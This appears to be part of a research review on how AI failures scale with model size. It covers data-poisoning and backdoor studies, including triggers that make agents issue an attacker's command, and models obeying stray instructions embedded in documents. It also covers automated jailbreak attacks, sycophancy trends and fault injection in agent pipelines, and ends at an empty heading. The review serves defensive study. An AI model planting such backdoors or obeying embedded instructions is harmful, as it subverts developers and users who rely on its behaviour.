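Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested many more models: 24 open ones from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and measured how far this raised its score for answering harmful requests, for political bias, or for writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. All three scores tended to rise more in larger models. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically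 significant for the first two behaviours (*p* = 0.001 and 0.022) but not for the third (*p* = 0.129).

In one family, Gemma 2, the larger versions learned less of the first two behaviours than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually robust large ones.

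All 24 models saw 5,000 examples, so a 2% poisoning rate meant 100 poisoned examples at every model size. The results therefore suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of poisoned data, but they do not show what happens when the amount of clean data grows with model size.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that planting a reliable backdoor in Qwen 2.5 through fine-tuning took at least 23 poisoned examples in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 15 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the direction agrees with most earlier results. In the smaller model, average accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% regardless of the number of poisoned examples, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

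A likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both mention this. It is usually an advantage, but it also means that fewer corrupted examples are enough to affect the model.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues increased the model size and the clean data together, as developers usually do. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio meant to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

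They compared the *perplexity* of what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using 300 test prompts. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

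The number of poisoned examples an attack needs could stay constant across model sizes because two effects cancel out. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, but their extra clean data may dilute the poison. Models trained on half and double the usual data help separate these effects. At a fixed model size, this fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack, which suggests that dilution was weak over that range.

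The experiment only places the required number between 100 and 250 for each model, so the number could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest without being detected. Over the same range, the training data grew by a factor of almost 22. If the required number rises as a power of the amount of data, that power is below about 0.3, whereas a fixed share of the data would mean a power of 1. At a power of 0.3, a hundred times more data would still raise the number about fourfold. The largest model in the experiment is also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

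Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model, Pythia 6.9B, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed more of these examples when many of them fell within the same training step. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of successive steps that include some poison. If so, the number of poisoned documents is only an approximate measure.

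In the other experiment, fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

The required number of poisoned examples does depend on what the model has to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. With nine strings, some training runs did not learn the backdoor reliably even from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one simple behaviour with one simple trigger.

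### The size of the error

The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The table compares the number of poisoned documents that sufficed with the numbers that two fixed-share rules would predict.

| | 600M parameters | 13B parameters |
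|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Predicted from the smallest model's share (0.0035%) | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Predicted from a share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

A tester who correctly measured the share of corrupted data the smallest model tolerates and applied it to the largest model would have overestimated the largest model's tolerance by a factor of about 22. Starting from 0.1% would have raised that factor to more than 600, because 0.1% was already 29 times too high for the smallest model. But earlier researchers used 0.1% as an amount an attacker might control, without claiming it was the minimum, so 22 is the fairer measure of the extrapolation error. It equals the growth in training data, so if the number of corrupted examples an attack requires stays constant, the error will keep growing as training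 sets do.

### When clean data dilutes poison

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help explain when clean data should dilute poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε rises. If the training objective is smooth, the damage should normally grow as ε². In their pretraining runs it grew as a fractional power of ε, and they looked for a mechanism that could produce one.

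The mathematical model is a form of linear regression that learns *P* parameters from *D* examples, each of which affects only one parameter. Some examples contain extreme values. The chance that a value exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a smaller *q* means more extremes. The learner clips values at a limit τ. Raising the limit preserves more of the information in the extremes but also lets a poisoned example distort its parameter more, so an intermediate limit works best. The best limit depends on how much clean data each parameter gets.

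If *P* and *D* grow in proportion, each parameter has only a few clean examples. Most parameters receive no poison, but one that does has too little clean data to outweigh it, and its squared error is of order τ². The share affects only how many parameters are hit, so the poison adds damage of about ετ². Clipping adds about τ^(−*q*). At the best τ, the total damage is proportional to

ε^(*q*/(*q* + 2)).

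If there is far more data than there are parameters, every parameter receives many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each parameter by only about ετ, and clipping shifts it by about τ^(−(*q* − 1)). The damage is the square of the combined shift, and at the best τ it is proportional to

ε^(2 − 2/*q*).

With *q* = 2, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. For *q* below about 1.24, the damage instead falls faster in the first case.

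The first case resembles one where harm depends on the number of poisoned examples, because each does its full damage wherever it lands, while the second resembles one where harm depends on their share of the data, because plentiful clean data outweighs them. This difference may explain the backdoor results, since clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger and adding more of them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. That explanation goes beyond the theory, however, because Halder and colleagues model the overall loss of quality, not the number of documents a backdoor needs, and even in their first case the average damage falls as the poisoned share falls. They also acknowledge that applying the result to real language models requires further assumptions.

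*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a backdoor trigger must be when a share π of the training data is poisoned. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it displaces the input. A model with fixed features responds only to the average shift in the poisoned examples, so its weights move in proportion to πα. A triggered input is also displaced by α, so the output changes in proportion to πα². To keep this effect constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

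A model that learns features can develop a detector that responds to the square of the displacement. Both what it learns and how strongly it responds then grow with α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴, and α need only grow as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant. If π falls to a hundredth of its value, the trigger must be 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for a model with fixed features. In experiments on synthetic data and three small image datasets, neural networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than those with fixed features. An auditor who assumes fixed features would therefore overestimate how strong a trigger an attack needs.

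The paper presents this theory as consistent with the near-constant number of corrupted documents an attack needs, but the theory does not fully explain that number. Between the smallest and largest models in the pretraining experiment, the corrupted share of the training data fell by a factor of almost 22. The theory predicts that the trigger would then have to be 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 2.2 times as strong with learned ones, yet the attack succeeded without a stronger trigger. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it does not include the number of documents. It does explain why tests on clean inputs miss the fault, since accuracy on those inputs changes only in proportion to π².

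### What later training does to a planted behaviour

A model usually goes through several more rounds of training between pretraining and release. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. They did continue to train the German-switching models on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. It had worked almost perfectly in all three versions they followed but faded at different rates, so the success rate just after poisoning was a poor guide to how long the backdoor would last. In one version, it weakened faster than in another at first, but after 3,000 steps it was the stronger of the two.

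Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tracked a different kind of behaviour through instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning. They pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. This preference needed no trigger. They measured it by swapping the company names in a sentence and checking which version the model assigned a higher probability, then compared the result with that of a clean model of the same size.

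With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points after pretraining at every model size. Instruction tuning on clean examples left 40% of this rise in the smallest model (7.4 of 18.6 points) but only 14% in the largest (2.6 of 19.0 points). At the lowest poisoned share, 0.001%, about 60% of the rise remained in the smallest model and 21% in the largest.

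Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training data fixed as the data grew with model size, so the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. But they tested three shares, so models of different sizes can also be compared at nearly equal poisoned-token counts. The token counts below follow from their ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning |
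|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

In the first two rows the shares differ by a factor of ten, but the counts and the effects after pretraining are almost the same. The same is true of the last two rows. This fits the rule that the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The rule fails after instruction tuning, where the smaller model retains about three to four times as much of the preference as the larger one. The exact ratios are uncertain because each figure rests on only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, and chance could account for much of a rise of one or two points.

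In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in agents that write terminal commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned. Each model then went through three rounds of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The poisoned data was designed to make the models issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path.

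They reported two measures. One is the percentage of prompts on which the command appeared at least once in 32 tries, and the other is the percentage of all single tries that contained it. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% |
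| Rare string, single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| File path, at least once in 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| File path, single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 50.9% |

With the rare string, the behaviour was barely visible after pretraining. After fine-tuning, it appeared on 22.5% of prompts in one of the three runs but only 5.6% in another. Both figures count a prompt if any of 32 tries produced the command. This is a reasonable way to assess an attack, since an attacker may get many chances and need only one success, but it is a poor guide to how often a single request would go wrong. If every prompt had the same 2.2% risk on each try, about half of them would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. The average was 13.1%, so the successes must have been concentrated on particular prompts.

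Fine-tuning may not have strengthened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues attribute the low figures after pretraining to the model not having learned the test's chat format yet. The model may already have associated the trigger with the command in a way this test could not detect.

Larger models were more affected in this experiment. After all training, the file path triggered the command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With another type of poisoned text, the figure for the largest model was 3.2%, so the result depends heavily on what the poisoned text contains.

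The models in the two experiments overlap in size, so size alone cannot explain why one found that larger models retain less of the planted behaviour and the other found that they show more of it. Graf's models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter at every size, whereas Hu's were all trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 170 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Hu's larger models therefore had less training for their size. The planted behaviours also differed. General chat examples may dislodge a preference that affects every answer on a subject, but they are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they do little to correct the response to it.

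### Which extrapolations fail

For the simple backdoors in these experiments, a share of poisoned data measured in a small model does not apply to a larger one. The number of poisoned documents is a better guide, but only for a similar behaviour at the same stage of training. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a poisoned share of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. That was ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, but the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. With 20 times as many documents, the figure was 0.8%. They attribute the lower figure to noise, since they trained only one model at each share.

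Results from one stage of training do not carry over to the next either. A test right after pretraining would have overestimated the preference left in Graf's finished models, especially the larger ones. The same kind of test would have missed almost all of the rare-string backdoor in Hu's agents. To know how a released model behaves, a developer has to test it after its last round of training, in the format people will use.

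Even then, the harm depends on the system around the model. In the refund shop, for example, a backdoor in the deciding model would stay inactive if the summariser left the trigger out of its summary, even though testing the deciding model directly with the trigger would expose the backdoor.

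## Are larger models more easily misled by corrupted inputs?

Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data. In most faults that reach a deployed model, the model itself is sound, but the text it reads includes something wrong, irrelevant or meant for someone else. In some experiments, models cope better with such faults as they get larger, which fits their generally better understanding of text. In others, they cope worse as they get larger.

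### The first tasks where size hurt

In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues described the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. One task asked for a phrase that starts like a famous saying but ends differently. For example, a prompt might ask for a saying that ends in "bus" and supply the opening "The early bird catches the". A small model may not have learned the proverb well enough to favor "worm", but a larger model has learned it thoroughly, and this can outweigh the instruction. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists strong prior expectations like this one among the causes of worse performance that the contest identified, along with unwanted imitation and distracting side tasks.

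Wei and colleagues then tested a wider range of model sizes and found that many of these declines were U-shaped, with performance recovering in the largest models. Adding one worked example to the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, also reduced some of the failures. A decline across the sizes tested may therefore reverse just above the largest one.

### Stray instructions in a document

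The proverb task builds the conflict into the question. In deployed systems, conflicting text often arrives by accident, as comments and formatting notes left in a document. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that measures how models handle such text.

Each test item has one real instruction, such as translating a text or extracting information from it. The text also contains three stray instructions. The researchers drew these from a list of more than 40 and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, work them in as natural side remarks. In one item, the user wants the names, places, times and events in a report on a server failure. In comments below the report, colleagues ask each other for lines of at most 15 characters, Python code in the standard style, and key points as a numbered list. The model should extract the information and ignore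 all three requests.

The researchers used three formats: the instruction and the text in one message, the text first and the instruction in a later message, or the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each answer did the task, ignored each of the three stray instructions and had the right format. An answer passed only if it met all five criteria.

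Without extended reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of items, averaged over the three formats, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. If every failure came from following a stray instruction, and the three stray instructions in each item acted independently, the smallest model would follow each one about 13% of the time and the largest about 28%. The smallest model probably also fails some items because it does the task badly, so the real gap in how often the two models follow stray instructions may be wider.

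Su and colleagues attribute the decline to helpfulness. In their account, a small model processes the whole text as material, while a large one picks out structure, treating part of the text as the real content and the remarks around it as requests. Training has made the large model good at finding instructions and likely to follow them, so it also follows instructions that were never meant for it. This resembles a likely explanation for data poisoning, that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn faster.

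To look for evidence of this, they took 131 failed answers from the largest model and measured the perplexity that six smaller models assigned to these answers and to correct ones. The ratio of the two perplexities indicates how strongly a model favours the correct answer.

| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of failed answers | 11.96 | 15.27 | 8.77 | 5.80 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
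| Perplexity of correct answers | 5.33 | 5.98 | 4.85 | 4.00 | 3.37 | 2.85 |
| Ratio | 2.24 | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.30 |

All six models favour the correct answers on average, but the larger ones do so less strongly. The test may exaggerate this difference in two ways. The failed answers all came from the largest model in the family, and the larger models may write more like it. Larger models also assign lower perplexity to almost any fluent text, which pushes the ratio towards 1. If the logarithms of both perplexities had fallen in the same proportion, the ratio at 32B would have been about 1.7, so this second effect explains only part of the drop to 1.30.

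A training experiment gives better evidence on whether size itself causes the problem. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 new items, rewarding each answer for the share of the five criteria it met. Its average pass rate rose from 59.1% to 69.3%, above the smallest model's 66.0%, and its scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly. The new items came from the same generator as the test, which probably inflates the gain. Still, a model of this size can evidently learn to leave stray instructions alone. The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, so whatever it measures cannot explain most of the gain.

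Letting the models reason before answering lowered pass rates for ordinary Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised them for three models that use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. One of the three is the 235-billion-parameter model, which recovers part of its loss when it reasons first. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this design from that of size, because they had no ordinary models as large. But another of the three has only 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest ordinary model that reasoning harmed, so total size may not be the deciding factor.

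### Irrelevant text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found the opposite trend in the same family of models. They took questions and tasks from 11 existing benchmarks and added either random documents, random conversations, or text that looked relevant but was useless. They filtered out distractors that changed the correct answer or gave it away, then compared each model's score with its score on the clean version.

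Among six Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less performance when their inputs were corrupted. Most of the improvement came between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models were nearly equal.

The relevant-looking distractors still hurt large models considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38%, while the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell by 81%. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down, and the smaller model's score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages, the losses would be about 29% and 45%.

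The two studies probably disagree because their benchmarks count different errors. In DistractionIF, a model fails by acting on the stray text, and one that never recognises an instruction there cannot make that mistake. In *Lost in the Noise*, a model that overlooks the distractor must still find the right answer in the remaining text, which takes ability that usually grows with size. The range of sizes tested does not explain the disagreement. *Lost in the Noise* compared sizes only up to 32 billion parameters, but the pass rate in DistractionIF had already dropped from 66.0% to 59.1% by 8 billion.

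A model can get better at both recognising instructions and dismissing the wrong ones, yet obey more stray instructions overall. Suppose a small model recognises 15% of stray instructions and obeys all of those, while a larger one recognises 90% and dismisses 70% of those. The small model obeys 15% of stray instructions and the larger one obeys 27%. A third model that recognised every stray instruction and dismissed 95% of them would obey only 5%. Performance across the three models would then form the U-shape that Wei and colleagues found.

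The refund shop could encounter both kinds of fault in one request. Suppose an editor had left the comment "keep this to one sentence" on the old draft policy. A larger summariser would probably be better at ignoring the irrelevant documents on delivery, but it might also be more likely to follow the comment and drop the note that the $5,000 limit awaits approval.

Lee and colleagues also gave some models tools, such as a retriever and a calculator. With clean inputs, the tools improved the models' scores. With distractors, the models did worse with the tools than without them, partly because misleading text led them to keep calling the retriever, which added more irrelevant material.

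### Longer reasoning

Reasoning for longer can also make a model more vulnerable to distraction. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,500 very easy counting questions for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, and the answer to every one is two. A typical question states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have.

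Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

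A model that is already confused tends to reason for longer, so length may be a symptom of confusion. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues ran a second version in which the prompt set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 still did worse when it reasoned for longer, so the extra reasoning does seem to harm its performance. DeepSeek R1 did not do worse, which suggests that its long answers were mostly a sign of confusion.

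The type of distractor mattered too. When the irrelevant statements were snippets of Python code and the prompt set the amount of reasoning, o3 became more accurate as it reasoned longer, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. In transcripts of their reasoning, models often consider the simple answer but return to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

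Lee and colleagues compared shorter and longer answers in the same way. On clean inputs, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on some benchmarks and lower accuracy on others. When the inputs contained relevant-looking distractors, it was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark they examined. They did not set the length themselves, so here too, length may not have caused the differences in accuracy.

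Extra reasoning is more like adding steps to a run than using a larger model, and its weak points differ from those of larger models. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly hurt performance on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. All the models in their study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

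### Declines on clean inputs

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones even on uncorrupted inputs. Saxena and colleagues tested 19 models that answer questions about images, from four families and ranging from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. They divided eight standard benchmarks into narrow categories, then compared every pair of models within each family. The larger model did better in about three quarters of the 10,434 comparisons, but in 375 of them (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

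Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance, since only 133 were statistically significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. Other cases show differences too large to dismiss as chance. On questions about fitting jigsaw pieces into a picture, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62%. A second model family, Molmo 2, showed a similar reversal on the same questions.

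Accuracy often rose and fell several times within a family. On one set of university engineering questions, InternVL3.5 scored as follows:

| Model size | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 30B | 38B | 241B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 31.0% | 51.7% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 27.6% |

Someone who tested only two of these sizes could have found an increase, a decrease or no difference. But clear reversals were rare across the full range of sizes. In three of the families, the smallest model was ahead of the largest by five questions or more in 9 of 666 comparisons.

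Saxena and colleagues then repeated the 375 comparisons with an instruction to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 of them, and the lead reversed in 101. The gaps would have narrowed somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected comparisons with large gaps, which tend to shrink when measured again. The smaller model also lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 comparisons, so better reasoning by the larger models does not fully explain the narrowing.

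These results matter for corrupted inputs because a tester needs to know how each model performs without the corruption. Lee and colleagues measured this, but Su and colleagues reported pass rates only for texts that contained stray instructions. Some of the decline they found could therefore reflect how larger models handle the underlying tasks. That is unlikely to explain a drop from 66% to 38%, but testing the models on the same texts without the stray instructions would show whether it does.

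### Deliberate attacks

Unlike an editor who leaves a comment in a document, an attacker is trying to mislead and can keep trying until something works. It is therefore useful to measure how much effort an attack takes, as well as how often it succeeds.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured this effort as computation. They ran three kinds of automated attack on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to see how much computation it took to get harmful answers to half of 200 requests. One attack used the model's gradients to search for effective text, another had a second model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third used ready-made templates.

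| Attack | Measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
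| | Success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from running a model with about 15 times as many parameters on each attempt, so the success rates are better evidence of resistance. Size gave real protection against the gradient attack but very little against the other two, which also take less compute.

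Size protects a model even less if an attacker can prepare the attack on a smaller one. Gradient attacks developed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. Running the attacks for more steps hardly raised that rate, so this method takes little compute but has limited success.

A defender can make a model more robust by training it on examples of attacks. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asked how the cost of this defence changes with model size, using data that Howe and colleagues had released. The data covered eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, that classify messages as spam or not. Let *N* be the number of parameters. The computation needed to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% grew roughly as

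*N*^0.60,

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computation for its defence. Because all eight had the same amount of pretraining text, their pretraining cost grew in proportion to *N*. The defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of the pretraining cost in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

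The true exponent may be higher. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, gradually strengthening the attacks. The small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated their compute use and made the large models' use look low by comparison. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle much. A spam classifier with 2.6 billion parameters is also very different from a current assistant.

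The defence worked only when it matched the attack. After training on a weaker attack that tried random tokens, no model of any size met the 10% target against the stronger attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar limit in models that score texts, including the kind of retriever the refund shop uses. Training against one attack often failed to protect against others, although combining several kinds of training gave broader protection.

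Training can raise a model's tolerance to one attack while lowering its tolerance to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training slightly increased the computation needed for the template attack, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The gradient attack never reached 50% success against the original model within ten steps, but it did against the version with extra training.

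Accidental and deliberate perturbations can also interact. When Lee and colleagues put random documents in front of prompts designed to bypass safety training, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38% to 49%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82% to 76%.

### Opposite trends in the same models

Most of these comparisons involve different models as well as different perturbations. Canale ran a pilot study that held more constant, correcting several faults in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with the same training recipe. If the exponent relating effort to model size were 1, the effort needed to correct a fault would grow in proportion to size. For false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, the exponent was −0.05, so the effort was about the same at every size. For a tendency to agree with whatever view the prompt expressed, it was 0.89, too close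 to 1 for Canale to tell whether larger models needed less effort relative to their size.

Canale also cites a study that found opposite trends for two faults in the Qwen2.5-VL family. Between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, reliance on shortcuts in the wording of a question fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while the tendency to go along with the user in questions about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. A tester who measured only one of these faults would have recommended a different model depending on which fault it was.

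Whether larger models are more easily misled therefore depends on the kind of perturbation, and a trend for one kind is poor evidence about another. To find out whether a larger summariser would be safer, the refund shop has to test both the old model and the new one on irrelevant documents, stray comments and deliberate attacks separately.

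## What does one faulty component do to a multi-stage AI pipeline?

The refund shop could run all three tests on its summariser and still not know what the deciding model does with a bad summary. It could find out through *fault injection*, inserting a known fault into a running system and observing the effects. In 2026, several groups did this with *compound AI systems*, which combine several models, tools or data sources to do one job. Some faults did less damage than expected from testing the component alone, and others did more.

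### A lost or damaged message

A pipeline can fail even when all its components work, if something goes wrong with the messages between them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such failures in more than 29,000 runs of small teams of agents. The 100 tasks ranged from shopping on a website to fixing software, and the models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each team, a worker agent gathered evidence with tools and passed it on for checking and a final decision.

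The main experiment used six faults. In one, the request to the worker never arrived. In the other five, the message carrying the worker's evidence to the next agent never arrived, missed its deadline, lost some of its content, had some of its content altered, or was replaced by an out-of-date one.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. Testing each agent alone would not have predicted these failures, because no agent was faulty.

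Zhou and colleagues report no overall success rate for runs without faults, so it is less clear how well the teams usually do. In a follow-up on forum tasks, the success rate without faults was 77.8%. For the main experiment, they compared runs that had a fault with matching runs that had none. When the matching run succeeded, the run with the fault failed at least 96.5% of the time in two of the three team layouts, and between 36.8% and 61.6% of the time in the third, depending on the model. Most of the failures therefore came from the faults rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

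In the *sequential* layout, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decider pass the work along a single line. In the *hierarchical* layout, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides. The *flat* layout is the sequential one with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the decider. With faults, the sequential layout succeeded 3.3% of the time, the hierarchical layout 3.2% and the flat layout 53.0%. The overall failure rate of 80.2% is roughly the average of the three layouts, but none of them failed at close to that rate.

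Under the independence prediction, the whole system fails if any part does, so no run with a fault should succeed. That was almost right for the sequential and hierarchical teams but far too pessimistic for the flat one.

These rates apply only to runs in which a fault reached an agent. When Zhou and colleagues instead disturbed the underlying network, for example by dropping or delaying packets, 36.0% of runs showed none of the symptoms they tracked. Some runs with correct answers also counted as failures. In one forum task, the run failed because three pieces of evidence required by the task's rules had gone missing.

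### Why the layout mattered more than the model

The flat layout's extra link carries a copy of the worker's evidence that the fault has not touched, so it can help only if the worker produced sound evidence. When the fault hit the request to the worker or the result of a tool, the flat layout changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Compared with the sequential layout, it raised the success rate by 66.5 points when the evidence was lost after leaving the worker, and by 42.3 points when the evidence arrived with altered content. The second gain may be smaller because the decider has to choose between a sound copy and an altered one.

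Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the point that the extra link bypasses, so the 53.0% figure partly reflects the choice of faults. In a follow-up, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault hit the usual path, but in none of 18 when the same fault hit every path that carried the evidence.

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the layout with changing the model, using 1,408 cases they had run with every combination of the two. Switching to the flat layout rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failed runs. Switching the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%, and these were mostly not the runs that the flat layout rescued. An extra link can deliver evidence that even a better model would otherwise never receive. The choice of model made more difference within the flat layout, where the evidence often did arrive.

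None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so a leading model might do better, perhaps by detecting the gap and repeating its request. But *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which injected 15 types of fault into agent teams, reports that stronger models did not help consistently. It also reports that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

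A team without a second path can still recover from a lost message if it gets another chance to collect the information. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with DeepSeek on the website administration tasks, where the worker called its tools repeatedly. When one tool result went missing, the worker later received another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded (67% of all 110). The 28 runs in which it received no further table all failed. When the loss came after the worker had finished, no run made another tool call and all 110 failed.

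The most harmful fault also varied with the task. In the flat layout, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software runs to fail. Ranking the two faults by their effect on shopping runs would therefore have given the wrong order for software runs.

### Failures without a signal

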